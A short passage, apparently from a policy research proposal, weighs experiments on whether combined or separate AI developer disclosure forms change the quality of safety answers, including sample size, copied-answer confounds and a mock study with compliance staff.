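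Each developer could instead use the single form for one model and separate forms for its next model, in random order. If developers' scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.6, about 26 developers would be enough to compare them. But a developer might copy its safety answer from the first model's filing into the second's, which would hide any difference between the formats.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by giving several hundred compliance staff the same invented company records and one working day to complete a form. This would show whether people write worse safety answers when they also have to report energy and data, but not whether a real company would run fewer tests. The researchers could then give the completed forms to members of the public, ask which model seemed safer, and check whether they had noticed the safety answers.
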